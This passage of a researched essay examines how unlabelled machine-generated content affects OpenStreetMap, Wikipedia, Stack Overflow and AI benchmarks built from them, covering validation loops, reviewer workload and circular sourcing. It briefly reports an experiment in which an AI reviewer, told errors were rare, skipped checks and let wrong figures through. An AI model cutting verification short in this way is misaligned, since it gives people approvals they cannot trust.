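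Adding information about time improved the results, plausibly because hundreds of new roads in one district within a few days may well come from a company's mapping campaign. But campaigns end and editing tools change, so a pattern from one year may be missing the next. Andorful and colleagues considered the time patterns too unstable to rely on for long. They expect detection to work best on recent contributions that people have hardly changed, which are also the most likely to still have an accurate label.

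### What mappers feared, and two ways errors can persist

Andorful and colleagues also analysed mappers' discussions of AI-generated roads. Many contributors accepted that AI speeds up mapping in neglected areas, but they complained about poor labelling, the loss of local knowledge and the influence of large companies. They also warned against treating machine output as authoritative. According to a November 2025 conference talk of the same title, mappers wanted standard labels on objects or changesets, and some called for more oversight by the OpenStreetMap Foundation, the nonprofit that supports the project.

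The study warns of two problems that could gradually make the map less accurate. One is a "validation loop", in which people or programs check machine-made data against other machine-made data. Suppose a model mistakes a dry riverbed for a track and a hurried mapper accepts it. A developer later trains a new model on OpenStreetMap, and it learns to make the same mistake. When the new model marks the riverbed as a track, the developer counts this as correct because the map shows a track there too. The match doesn't show that the new model is right, since both answers come from the first model's mistake. The developer could leave the track out of the test if it had an accurate source label, but not if someone had redrawn it without one.

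An "accountability sink" is an arrangement in which nobody answers for an error. The company that supplies the riverbed track can say that its suggestions need human approval, and the mapper can say that the company's software suggested the track and gave no warning. An experienced volunteer who reviews the area may assume that the mapper looked carefully. The record lists the mapper's account and perhaps the software, but neither the mapper nor the company feels responsible for the mistake.

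After the earthquake in Turkey and Syria in February 2023, volunteers used AI-generated data to map the affected areas quickly for rescuers. Fila and colleagues told an audience in 2023 that beginners accepted all the suggested roads automatically. Experienced mappers had to clean up afterwards, rather than the beginners or the company that had supplied the roads, and the organisers decided to stop using AI data.

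### An automatic gatekeeper in Dublin

Models can trace buildings much faster than volunteers can review them. Niroshan and Carswell (2026), in *Addressing GeoAI Governance*, propose that a program should do most of the reviewing. They built a prototype that sorts AI-generated outlines into three groups, which it accepts, sends to a person or rejects. It calculates a score from the shape of each outline:

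score = (perimeter × elongation × convexity) / (area × compactness × solidity)

Lower scores are better. Elongation measures how long and thin the building is. Convexity and solidity measure how free its outline is of dents and holes. Compactness is 4π × area / perimeter², which is 1 for a circle and about 0.79 for a square.

Perimeter therefore enters the formula three times, once directly and twice through compactness. A jagged edge that lengthens the perimeter by 20 per cent without changing the area raises this part of the score by 73 per cent, since 1.2³ is about 1.73. This helps the program catch the stair-like outlines that models often produce. As printed, the formula also depends on size, so doubling the length of a building's sides without changing its shape halves its score.

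To set the thresholds, Niroshan and Carswell scored 52,487 Dublin buildings already in OpenStreetMap. For each type of building, they used the score that 95 per cent of the existing buildings fall below, which was 0.46 for shops. The program accepts a shop outline that scores below 0.46, sends it to a person if it scores between 0.46 and 0.69 (one and a half times the threshold), and rejects it if it scores higher.

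The prototype accepted 93.6 per cent of 16,118 AI-generated outlines, sent 4.8 per cent to a person and rejected 1.6 per cent. Niroshan and Carswell say this reduces human review by a factor of 14. At their estimate of 30 seconds per building, the reduction would be about a factor of 20, from 134 hours for all the outlines to about 6.5 hours for the 775 sent to a person.

The pair then examined 50 of the rejected outlines. Thirty-eight had irregular edges, nine seemed to merge neighbouring buildings, and three were real apartment blocks with courtyards that the program should not have rejected. They did not audit the accepted outlines, where an unnoticed error is more harmful because no person would look at the outline before it reached the map. If 2 per cent of the accepted buildings did not exist, the map would contain about 300 imaginary buildings, more than the total number of rejected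 outlines.

"Accepted" means only that a building's shape is not unusual among the Dublin buildings already on the map. If a model mistakes a cloud's shadow for a building and traces it as a neat rectangle, the outline gets the same score as a real house with the same dimensions. The formula doesn't use the image, so the score can't show whether the building exists or has since been demolished. Niroshan and Carswell plan to deal with plausible but imaginary buildings by adding the image model's confidence estimates. For now, a mapper might notice the mistake when adding an address or building type, which the prototype leaves to people.

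The comparison data could also lead researchers to validate machine-made outlines against other machine-made outlines. Niroshan and Carswell took their "human-verified" Dublin buildings from the live map, keeping those that someone had edited since the start of 2023 and excluding those with unresolved error notes. An edit date does not prove that anyone checked the outline, and the filters they describe do not remove buildings with AI source tags. This may not matter much in Dublin if few buildings there are AI-generated, but in Cairo the same method would treat many machine-traced outlines as the human standard.

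One of the models they tested had also learned building shapes from OpenStreetMap, so it is unsurprising that its outlines resembled those on the map. Memduhoğlu found that AI-labelled buildings were more regular than hand-drawn ones, which suggests that machine output will generally score well on a shape test.

The prototype is useful for removing ugly outlines before a volunteer sees them. If OpenStreetMap adopted it, an accurate label would record that a program had tested the shape, with the threshold and the date. The system instead labels doubtful outlines "human-verified" when a person approves them. That is reasonable for the 775 buildings that someone has compared with the image, but the label would be wrong for the roughly 15,000 that nobody has.

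### Which rules apply to AI edits

OpenStreetMap's code for automated edits does not mention AI, but it would apply to the Dublin prototype's automatic uploads because nobody reviews each outline. Niroshan and Carswell hope their thresholds can help enforce the code, but a shape score can't replace the discussion with local mappers that the code requires.

It is harder to decide whether the code covers a mapper who accepts AI suggestions one at a time. Contributors argued about this in August and September 2025 in *Rapid's Data Integration Capabilities*, a thread on OpenStreetMap's forum. Mateusz Konieczny, an experienced mapper, had posted a short recording of someone accepting building outlines, including an obviously broken one, with a quick selection and a keyboard shortcut. He thought this amounted to an import, which the code covers. A member of the team that built Rapid objected strongly,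 because the program makes users choose every building themselves.

The changeset would look the same whether the mapper had studied each outline for a minute or accepted it without thinking. Many buildings accepted within a few minutes would be a warning sign, but mappers can also review a batch carefully and upload it all at once.

OpenStreetMap's newer rules on AI mainly concern activities other than mapping. In June 2025 its moderators approved a policy on chatbots and AI in discussion spaces, according to *Proposed change to moderation policy regarding AI*. The policy went to the Foundation's board, which noted in its minutes that bot and AI posts on the forums were increasing. In April 2026 the developers of the OpenStreetMap website were discussing how to handle low-effort AI-written code (Brasero, 2026, *How should we deal with zero-effort AI PRs?*). Neither discussion dealt with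 labels on map data. In a September conference abstract, *Measuring the Impact of AI Adoption on the Sustainability of OpenStreetMap*, Tockner (2026) still found no consistent way to identify AI contributions, and planned to estimate their share from the big companies' datasets, known AI tags and the use of Rapid.

Rules that apply to all organised editing, with or without AI, can still improve labelling. In February 2026 the Data Working Group, which handles disputes over edits, blocked an account involved in organised editing for the company aiMotive. Snijder, acting for the group, lifted the block after the editors documented their work on the wiki and promised better changeset comments and source information. Such rules are easier to enforce with a company that has a contact person than with thousands of separate volunteers.

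Another suggestion would help mappers judge an import before it happens. In *About mapping features with computer vision*, a forum discussion about importing objects such as swimming pools, one contributor proposed showing local mappers examples of the worst, average and best shapes in the planned data. The mappers could then ask for a stricter threshold, or ask for a pool to be marked with a simple point if the model had found it but traced it badly.

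### Speed in unmapped regions and knowledge from the ground

Supporters of AI mapping point out that volunteers have mapped little of the world in detail. According to Fila and colleagues' 2023 presentation, countries with medium or low human development had 46 per cent of the world's population in 2020 but only 28 per cent of the buildings and 16 per cent of the roads in OpenStreetMap. After floods in the Indian state of Kerala in August 2018, local mappers asked Facebook for help. Within days of preparing the data, 34 of the company's mappers added more than 21,500 roads. A rescue team trying to reach a village is better off with an imperfect road map than with none.

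The Humanitarian OpenStreetMap Team, a nonprofit that organises mapping for aid work, compared AI-assisted mapping with tracing by hand in 2021. Most participants were new to AI assistance, and a majority were likely to make it part of their work, according to bo_hot (2021), who posted the results. Some mappers want more automation. In *Revolutionizing building import in Poland with AI*, a 2023 diary post, NorthCrab wanted tools that need "little to no human intervention", so that mappers would not have to keep repeating the same task.

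Other mappers value what people learn by visiting a place or living there. A satellite image may show a track but not the locked gate that blocks it, and it does not show what residents call their street. Participants in a July 2023 webinar warned that AI data was often less accurate than the work of inexperienced mappers, and that people tended to treat predictions as the truth. They recommended particular care in dense areas and informal settlements, where a model can easily merge houses that are close together.

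Local mappers are also the people most likely to correct the map later. GIScience Blog suggests that a relatively small group probably adds most of the AI-generated buildings. If a company fills in a district before anyone there has started mapping, residents get a useful map sooner, but newcomers may find fewer obvious things to map first. Some participants in the 2023 webinar, however, said that AI encouraged people to join in.

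The two approaches can work together if a machine draws the first outline and someone with local knowledge corrects it. HeiGIT's *AI-assisted mapping* describes an experiment to measure what people add at that stage. Thirty-seven student mappers at two universities in Ghana edited AI-generated roads in regions they knew, and could accept a road unchanged if they saw nothing to improve. The organisers gave some students the same area without telling them, to compare how different people edited identical roads. The organisers plan to use the edits to work out which roads reviewers should check first.

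## Does human approval still mean that someone checked?

Banning, labelling, recording checks and preserving old copies all depend on human reviewers. All four work less well if there are too few reviewers, if reviewers approve text without comparing it with its sources, or if the sources are unreliable.

### Minutes to write, hours to check

Suppose a chatbot writes an article with 20 citations in three minutes. A reviewer who spends five minutes opening and reading each source needs 100 minutes, more than 30 times as long. Contributors who checked the sources themselves before publishing would get a much smaller speed-up from the chatbot. If the article would have taken ten hours to write by hand, they would finish it less than six times as fast.

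On the English Wikipedia, newer editors can submit drafts to a queue called Articles for Creation, where experienced editors approve or decline them. A Wikimedia Phabricator task describes a concern that AI-generated content is adding significantly to the work of volunteers who patrol the site.

If the reviewers of such a queue have 40 hours a day between them, they can fully check 24 of these drafts. If 30 arrive each day, the queue grows by six a day and reaches 600 after 100 days, which is 25 days' work. If 60 arrive, the reviewers can keep up only by spending 40 minutes on each draft, or two minutes per source, which is hardly enough to find a passage in a long report. The site would still show an approval for every accepted draft, and readers could not tell whether reviewers had spent five minutes on each source or two. The Korean Wikipedia's daily limit on WikiVault slows the arrival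 of drafts.

*Millions of Volunteers Are Keeping the Internet Human. For Now* (Gilbert, 2026) is by a researcher who also moderates AskHistorians, a Reddit forum where experts answer history questions. Gilbert describes keeping machine text out as a new job for moderators, "as grueling as it is fraught". Gilbert credits such volunteers with keeping the AI-generated share of Reddit and Wikipedia far below LinkedIn's, which may be as high as 40 per cent.

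### When it pays to stop checking

Even a conscientious person has to stop checking at some point. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models this decision for someone reviewing an AI draft. Let q be the probability that the draft contains an important error, and κ the average number of minutes it takes to find one. Repairing the error takes R minutes. If nobody finds it, it later costs people c minutes. After V minutes of checking, the probability that the draft still contains an unfound error is

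q × e^(−V/κ).

The next minute of checking finds the error with a probability of about 1/κ times this amount, and finding it saves c − R minutes. Checking therefore stops being worthwhile when the probability of an unfound error falls to

κ / (c − R).

In Lijo's example, an error takes five minutes to find on average, ten minutes to repair and 600 minutes to sort out later. A careful reviewer should therefore stop checking when the chance that an error remains falls to 5/590, or about 0.85 per cent. If one draft in five contains an error, that takes about 16 minutes. With a better model, the reviewer could stop sooner, but just as many errors would get through unless the model's error rate was below 0.85 per cent.

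If the reviewer believes the model is ten times as reliable as it is, they stop after about four minutes and let errors through in 8.5 per cent of drafts. This saves them about 12 minutes per draft, but counting the extra errors, the total loss is 33.5 minutes.

On Wikipedia, most of the trouble an error causes falls on readers and other editors. A contributor who expects an error to cause them only 20 minutes of trouble has a stopping point of 5/10, or 50 per cent, and so has no selfish reason to check a draft. The model allows for at most one important error per draft, which is too few for many of the articles that Wiki Education examined.

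### Judgements that newcomers have not learned to make

Zhou, Cho and Terveen (2025), in *LLMs in Wikipedia*, interviewed 16 editors who had used language models for their edits. Five of the interviews were by email. They recruited editors through a public invitation, messages to those who seemed to be using the models, and referrals. Nine had been on Wikipedia for more than five years and four for two years or less.

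Newcomers to Wikipedia have traditionally started with small jobs such as correcting grammar, and learned the rules from other editors' reactions. With a chatbot, they can start with a whole article. They have to judge whether its tone is neutral, whether its sources are acceptable and whether those sources support the text before they have learned how. One newcomer told researchers that even after reading the output several times, they did not know whether it was good. They saw the problem only when another editor pointed it out.

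An editor with 20 years' experience told Zhou and colleagues that he could quickly accept or reject a model's suggestions, but that a new user would "just accept, accept, accept the edit". He was giving his opinion of other people, and the researchers neither watched anyone edit nor checked the resulting articles. They can use their 16 interviews to explain how the problem arises, but not to estimate how common it is.

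Experienced participants said the models had helped them, and described checking claims against sources and heavily rewriting the output. One reported that fewer people had needed to correct his work over the previous two years. One also generated answers repeatedly and compared several chatbots to see whether they agreed. This is a much weaker test than checking sources because the chatbots may all have learned the same mistake.

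Other editors tended to reject newcomers' AI-assisted work and accept that of veterans. One veteran received praise for copyediting a section "better than he had ever seen before", although ChatGPT had done the work. The veterans may have earned these approvals by editing the output well, but approvers could see only good prose from a trusted account and couldn't tell from that whether the veteran had checked it.

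### How readily people accept fluent text

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) measured how often people check a chatbot's citations. They paid 303 people to ask ten questions each and rate how much they trusted the answers. Some participants saw no citations, while others saw one or five per answer. Some of those who saw citations got ones picked at random from searches for other people's questions.

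Participants checked a citation in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations, just under 10 per cent. They may have read even fewer sources, since pointing the mouse at a citation was enough to display its web address. Participants trusted answers with citations more than answers without, even when the citations were random, though they trusted answers with relevant citations more. They trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one. Participants who checked a citation trusted the answer less, perhaps because doubt had led them to check.

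Wikipedia reviewers have volunteered to check, so they probably do better than people earning two dollars for a short online task. But professional training doesn't guarantee careful checking. Lijo discusses an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues in which consultants used a language model on a task chosen because the model handled it badly. They finished faster than consultants without the model and were 19 percentage points less likely to be right. They may have trusted the model too much, or not cared enough about an experimental task to check.

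AI advice can also make people less willing to admit ignorance. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports this effect even when the advice is wrong and people have an incentive to be accurate. A review form that offers only "approve" and "decline" gives an unsure reviewer no way to record doubt, so a third option, "could not verify", would be useful.

Labelling text as AI-generated may make reviewers more sceptical of it. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), a study of AI-assisted scientific writing, cites experiments by Fiedler and Döpke with German theses. Evaluators preferred texts labelled as human-written to identical texts labelled as AI-generated, even when the label was wrong. Unlabelled machine text does not raise this suspicion, but a reviewer who rates a text lower because of its label still has not checked it.

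### The collapse in Stack Overflow's questions

Stack Overflow has lost most of the people who used to ask questions there. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) gives the numbers from the site's public database.

| Period | New questions |
|---|---|
| 2016, the highest year | 2,183,926 |
| 2022 | 1,336,266 |
| 2023 | 788,512 |
| 2024 | 398,648 |
| 2025 | 108,981 |
| January to July 2026 | 12,322 |

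Stack Overflow had 1,076 new questions in June 2026 and 1,442 in July, compared with 207,204 in March 2014, its busiest month. These counts leave out deleted questions, and moderators and users have had longer to delete the older ones, so the true fall is probably a little steeper.

Questions on Stack Overflow had already fallen by 39 per cent between 2016 and 2022, so ChatGPT cannot be the only cause of the decline. New users had long complained of a hostile reception. To separate ChatGPT's effect from the existing decline, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, in *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023), compared how posting changed after ChatGPT's release on Stack Overflow and on four sites they expected it to affect less: Stack Overflow's Russian- and Chinese-language counterparts and two mathematics sites. For example, if posting fell by 24 per cent on Stack Overflow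 and by 10 per cent on the others, the relative fall would be 1 − 0.76/0.90, or about 16 per cent.

The study's early estimate was a fall of 15.6 per cent. A later version put it at 25 per cent within six months of ChatGPT's release, according to *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026). The method assumes that all the sites would otherwise have followed similar trends. It also can't fully separate the chatbot's effect from that of the moderators' ban on its answers, which came at almost the same time. No comparable estimate covers the much larger fall since 2023.

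*LLMs and Stack Overflow Discussions* (2024) found that the number of answers also fell, from 543,533 in a period before ChatGPT to 425,391 in a period after it, a drop of 22 per cent. The number of questions with an accepted answer fell by 26 per cent. These are before-and-after counts, so they include any decline that would have happened without ChatGPT.

Losing easy questions might be good for a site with too few reviewers. In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) analysed more than two million Stack Overflow questions from 2020 to 2025 and had an AI system grade the difficulty of a sample. Advanced questions rose from 15 to 53.8 per cent of the total, while basic ones fell from about a third to 6.7 per cent. The easy questions disappeared mainly from topics on which the site already had plenty of material.

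But the number of advanced questions can fall even as their share rises, because the site now receives far fewer questions overall. Han and colleagues based these percentages on questions about Python. If the whole site followed the same pattern, it received roughly 200,000 advanced questions in 2022 and fewer than 60,000 in 2025. Those that remain need reviewers with more expertise, and fewer people now come to the site with a problem that might lead them to test an old answer. Stack Overflow holds about 36 million answers, many of which will go out of date. The question counts do not measure how many people still read or correct those answers.

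People kept asking one another questions on Reddit, which saw nothing like the decline on Stack Overflow. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) compared Reddit communities whose questions a chatbot could answer directly with other Reddit communities. The results rule out a fall of more than 3.4 per cent in the main study period. An earlier study of Reddit advice communities reported a fall of 8.3 per cent, so the choice of communities may matter.

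### Wikipedia's editors and readers

Wikipedia has had no such collapse. Reeves, Świeczkowska and colleagues (2026) analysed nearly 25 years of edits to the English edition in *The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System*. They calculated that monthly edits to articles had fallen by 55 per cent from their peak around 2007, and the number of people editing articles each month had fallen by 69 per cent. The most active 1 per cent of editors made a growing share of the edits to articles and discussion pages. If a few of them left, the remaining editors would have to take on a lot of work.

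Most of this decline came before ChatGPT. After its release, edits to policy pages immediately fell by 22 per cent relative to article edits, and edits to policy discussion pages fell by 25 per cent. Reeves and colleagues found no lasting change in the longer trends. Because they used article edits as the comparison, they could not tell whether ChatGPT had changed article editing itself. Edit counts also do not measure how many of the remaining editors open sources.

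*Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (2025) grouped articles up to six months old by how closely they resembled what ChatGPT would write on the same subject. After ChatGPT's release, edits to the similar articles changed little, while edits to the dissimilar ones rose. This suggests that editors shifted their attention towards subjects where a chatbot was a poor substitute, but not that they left.

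The fall in readers may matter more in the long run, because readers notice mistakes and some become editors. TechCentral.ie reports that human visits to Wikipedia have dropped by 8 per cent, while visits by AI companies' programs have grown. Wales called the drop "meaningful" but "not a disaster". Henner (2026), a former chair of the Wikimedia Foundation's board, is more worried. In *Wikipedia at 25*, Henner points out that page views fell by 9 per cent between 2016 and early 2026, while the internet grew by 83 per cent.

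Reeves and colleagues cite earlier work that found a link between the number of readers and the number of contributors. If that link holds, people who get Wikipedia's facts from a chatbot are less likely to become reviewers. An 8 per cent fall is small compared with the growth in machine-written drafts, so for now the extra text probably strains reviewers more than the loss of readers does.

### When the source is machine-made too

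A reviewer may open every footnote and still learn little if a language model wrote the cited site. Such sites are made to look like real newspapers, usually to earn advertising money or spread propaganda. The French technology news site Next had identified 1,000 of them in French by January 2025 and nearly 20,000 by November 2026, according to *IA et faux médias* (Truong, 2026), a joint article by Next and Wikimédia France, the association that supports Wikipedia in France. By April 2026, almost 40 per cent of people in France were visiting at least one of the 250 most popular of these sites each month, up from 25 per cent the previous October.

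LaLIST's *Sites d'infos générés par IA* (2026) reported that Wikipedia contained more than 30,000 references to 2,187 of the sites on Next's list, or about one in nine of them. Wikipedia cited each of those 2,187 sites about 14 times on average. Checking every reference would take about 2,500 hours at five minutes each.

Next's staff judge by eye whether a site is mostly AI-generated. In 2025 Next gave Wikipedia's editors an earlier list of just over 800 such sites cited on Wikipedia, and the editors' checks found no false positives. This is good evidence about the sites but weaker evidence about the individual statements that cite them. A generated article may correctly paraphrase a real news report, in which case an editor should replace the reference and keep the sentence. Some references may also be older than the generated text, if someone bought a defunct newspaper's web address and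 filled it with new articles.

Volunteers are removing references to 31 of the sites in December 2026, one site for each day. At the average of 14 references per site, that would remove only about 430 references, or 1.4 per cent of the total. They can remove far more by choosing the most frequently cited sites.

### How an error comes to confirm itself

Generated sites can also turn Wikipedia's own mistakes into apparent evidence. Suppose a market hall opened in 1878.

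1. In March, a Wikipedia editor types 1887 by mistake and gives no source.
2. In May, the owner of a generated news site asks a language model for an article about the town. The model takes the date from Wikipedia, and the owner publishes the article under an invented reporter's name.
3. In July, another Wikipedia editor notices that the date has no footnote, searches for one and cites the generated article.
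4. In August, a reviewer opens the footnote, finds the year 1887 and approves the sentence.
5. In September, a resident changes the year to 1878 because that is the date above the door. Someone reverses the change because the old date has a source and the new one does not.

This is circular sourcing. It happened before language models, whenever a journalist copied a fact from Wikipedia and an editor then cited the journalist. Machine-generated sites make it easier and more frequent. As with Chris Pratt's ranking in *People*, an accurate record of the August check would show a match.

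The footnote adds no evidence for the date, because the site copies Wikipedia and would have repeated any date it found there. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that 1887 is right. An independent historian might give the same year 95 per cent of the time if it is right and 1 per cent of the time if it is wrong. If the historian does give 1887, the probability rises to 0.76/(0.76 + 0.002), or 99.7 per cent. With the copying site it stays at 80 per cent, because the site would give 1887 whether the year is right or wrong.

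A reviewer can detect the circle from the edit history, which shows that the date entered Wikipedia in March, two months before the cited article appeared. The first editor therefore cannot have found the date in that article. A later source can still be independent, for example if its author visited the town archive, but a reviewer should look for signs of that. The owner of a generated site can also put a false date on an article, and then only an archived copy of the page would show when it really appeared.

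### Directing reviewers to the doubtful claims

Those who think volunteers can cope reply that volunteers don't need to read everything, because software can show them where to look. The simplest such tool is a list of machine-generated sites. Next offers a free browser extension that warns people when they open a site on its list, and a Wikipedia reviewer who sees the warning can reject the source in seconds instead of minutes. The list will always lag behind, since Next receives dozens of new reports every week.

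Citations to real sources that do not support the text are harder to detect. A Wikipedia volunteer has built an AI tool that looks for such mismatches, according to 林, but Lebleu said it makes mistakes too. Such a tool can still guide a person, as ChatGPT's reports guided Bayer.

For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several language models and two commercial reviewing tools. The best system found 71 errors and the worst found 30. Together they found 93, so running several tools helps. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper.

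Litvak did not count false alarms, which would also add up when a reviewer combines several tools. Planted errors may be easier or harder to find than real ones, and checking a psychology paper differs from checking an encyclopedia article whose sources are scattered across the web. The results show that current systems can find many errors, but not how much time they would save a Wikipedia reviewer.

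Like a person, an AI reviewer can skip checks when it is told that errors are rare. Lijo had one compare drafts containing nine figures with companies' official filings. When he told it that the drafter's error rate was a tenth of the true rate, it checked seven fewer figures per draft. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5 per cent of drafts, compared with none when it was given the true rate.

Imperfect tools could still help considerably. Suppose that in the earlier example of a queue that receives 60 drafts a day, each draft has 20 citations, three of which do not support the text. With 40 hours a day between them, reviewers who read everything can finish 24 drafts and find 72 of the day's 180 bad citations. If a tool flags four citations per draft, two of them bad, checking only the flagged ones takes 20 hours and finds 120 bad citations across all 60 drafts. The reviewers can spend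 the other 20 hours checking 240 unflagged citations chosen at random, which should turn up about 15 more bad ones and show how much the tool misses. They would then have opened about eight of the 20 sources in an average draft, and an accurate approval record would list the ones they opened.

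## What unmarked machine content does to the testing and supervision of AI

Developers test an AI system's factual knowledge by comparing its replies with reference answers that they treat as correct. Many of these answers come from Wikipedia, so a wrong date that a hurried reviewer approved there can become the "correct" answer in a test. If tests remain reliable despite a few such mistakes, losing track of machine text is mainly a problem for Wikipedia's readers; otherwise, it also affects how developers judge and train later AI systems.

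### Where tests get their answers

OpenAI's SimpleQA is a benchmark, or standard test, of short factual questions, such as who received an engineering award in 2010. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) reports that paid trainers wrote its 4,326 questions and other trainers answered them independently. Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500 of the questions, and the next most common site for only 410. A cleaned version from Google researchers, SimpleQA Verified, was still in use in August 2026, when *Thomson* (2026) listed it among the tests for a new model.

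Google's FACTS Parametric test is meant to measure what models remember. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, required a Wikipedia page to support each of its 2,104 answers, because developers almost certainly train their models on Wikipedia. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, drafted the answers with the help of a search engine. Three people then checked each one and looked for a Wikipedia page that confirmed it. In a companion test of web searching, programs generated 1,200 of the 1,884 questions from Wikipedia.

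Other tests use whole articles. In *Wiki Live Challenge*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared encyclopedia articles written by AI research agents with 100 Wikipedia articles, which they treated as expert human writing. They started with every article created between March and December 2025, kept the 304 that had passed Wikipedia's "Good Article" review, and chose those with many references and a detailed structure. None of these steps tests for machine-written text. Pangram's developers and WikiProject AI Cleanup estimate that about a fifth of new English articles and drafts were machine-written by late 2025. Articles that pass a review are hardly typical of new articles and drafts, but the selection doesn't ensure that people wrote all 100.

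*FreshStack* (2025) tests whether search systems can find the technical documents a programmer needs. It takes its questions and accepted answers from Stack Overflow, on topics that appeared on the site from 2023 onwards. All the answers were therefore posted after ChatGPT's release, and some users may have pasted theirs from a chatbot despite the site's ban on AI-generated answers.

For maps, the Dublin prototype is a 2026 example, since Niroshan and Carswell judged machine-traced buildings by comparing them with buildings already in OpenStreetMap. If a machine traced those too, this is the validation loop that worried Andorful and colleagues. By contrast, the labels in the road test SpaceNet were drawn on satellite images of Las Vegas, Paris, Shanghai and Khartoum, according to *WHU-Road3D* (2026). A nonexistent road in OpenStreetMap would not affect that test unless the people drawing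 the labels had consulted the map.

Wikipedia can also affect a score after the test is written, because people and programs look things up when they judge an AI system's reply. *Knowledge Pull Requests for Continual Document Authoring* (2026) describes Wikipedia as one of the sites that chatbots and AI search engines cite most. A judge misled by a machine-made error there may mark a correct reply wrong, even if the reference answer is right.

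Older tests are safer in this respect. *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026), a November study of how models recall facts, still uses questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, which date from 2017 and 2019. No chatbot wrote those answers, although some will have gone out of date.

### How a wrong reference answer can reverse a ranking

If a test writer types 1887 instead of 1878 for the opening of a market hall, every AI system that gives the right year loses the point, and hardly any system would gain it by answering 1887. When 6 per cent of the reference answers contain random slips like this, a system with a true accuracy of 80 per cent scores about 75.2 per cent, and one with a true accuracy of 76.4 per cent scores about 71.8 per cent. The slips lower both scores but don't change which system ranks first.

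An error made by a language model is different, because another model may make it too. For example, a chatbot might have confused the hall with one in a neighbouring town and put the wrong year into Wikipedia, where the test writer copied it. A system that makes the same mistake then gets the point, while one that gives the right year loses it.

In the following example, 6 per cent of the reference answers are wrong and came from a model. The two systems are equally good on the other 94 per cent.

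| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct where the reference is right | 80% | 80% |
| Correct where the reference is wrong | 80% | 20% |
| Repeats the wrong reference | 2% | 70% |
| True accuracy | 80.0% | 76.4% |
| Measured accuracy | 75.3% | 79.4% |

A's true accuracy is 0.94 × 80 + 0.06 × 80 = 80.0 per cent, and B's is 0.94 × 80 + 0.06 × 20 = 76.4 per cent. The test instead rewards agreement with the faulty references, so it gives A 0.94 × 80 + 0.06 × 2 = 75.3 per cent and B 0.94 × 80 + 0.06 × 70 = 79.4 per cent. A is really 3.6 points better but appears 4.1 points worse. In general,

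measured accuracy − true accuracy = e × (r − t),

where e is the share of wrong references, r is how often the system repeats them, and t is how often it gives the true answer to those questions.

The ranking reverses only if the two systems score similarly on the sound questions. If A led B by more than about 4.3 points on those questions, it would still rank first despite the faulty references. If 1 per cent of the references were wrong instead of 6, a lead of 0.7 points would be enough. Machine-made errors are therefore most likely to mislead a developer who is choosing between two similar versions of a system, a very common use of tests.

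### How many reference answers are wrong

Wei and colleagues had a third trainer answer 1,000 randomly chosen SimpleQA questions. A grading program marked 56 of the answers as wrong. The researchers read all 56 and attributed 15 to grading errors and 13 to the trainer's mistakes. The other 28 came from real problems with the question or its reference answer, and the researchers estimated SimpleQA's error rate at about 3 per cent. Some of these problems were ambiguities or conflicts between sources. For example, Wikipedia and the History channel's website give different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the US Naval Reserve.

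Problems were much more common in a harder selection of the same questions. For *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) first reduced the set to 1,218 questions by removing duplicates and favouring questions that leading models got wrong. They then removed 145 of these, or 12 per cent, because the question was ambiguous or the sources gave different answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score then rose from 54.0 to 56.5, and to 58.4 once they accepted a range of values for numerical answers.

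Choosing hard questions tends to concentrate the faulty ones, because a system that gives the right answer is marked wrong when the reference answer is wrong. Suppose 30 of 1,000 questions have wrong reference answers, and a developer keeps only the questions that several models "fail". If that leaves 27 of the faulty questions and 194 of the 970 sound ones, the faulty share rises from 3 to 12 per cent.

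Cheng and colleagues used a filter of this kind for FACTS Parametric. They kept a question only if none of five freely downloadable models matched Gemini's draft answer, so a question Gemini got wrong was dropped if any of the five made the same mistake. The errors left for the human checkers to catch would have been mostly those particular to Gemini, which a later Gemini model might well repeat.

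Gemini 3 Pro came first on FACTS Parametric with 76.4 per cent, almost 18 points ahead of the best model from another company. A handful of errors that three human checkers had missed could not explain a lead that large. They could matter more further down the table, where o3 and GPT-5 were only about one point apart.

Errors in Wikipedia do reach AI tests. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025), the study behind the estimate of 80 million inconsistent facts, also examined two tests based on the encyclopedia. Other Wikipedia content contradicted 4.0 per cent of the answers in AmbigQA, a question-answering test, and 7.3 per cent of the claims labelled as supported in FEVEROUS, a fact-checking test. One of these claims concerned a French duchy created in 1515. A Wikipedia table dated its creation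 to 1492, the year its first duke was born. A system could mark the claim true or false depending on which page it found.

AmbigQA and FEVEROUS date from 2020 and 2021, so chatbots did not cause these contradictions. In AmbigQA, 4.0 per cent of the answers conflict with something else in Wikipedia, as do 7.3 per cent of the supported claims in FEVEROUS. These figures show that contradictions in Wikipedia can get into tests built from it, but not how often machine-made errors do.

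Test developers also copy from one another. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) found that wrong answers in older tests had reappeared unchanged in newer ones. They gave 20,986 questions from seven benchmarks to 114 models and looked at how the answers varied with the models' ability. Better models choose the reference answer more often when a question is sound, so if they choose it less often, the reference answer is probably wrong. One reference answer flagged by this method was advice to business travellers that women in Japan are expected to take the lead in meetings.

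GPT-5.4 classified the labels as wrong on 95 per cent of the 200 questions that looked most suspicious. It did so after comparing assessments from several strong models, so the figure partly measures agreement among models.

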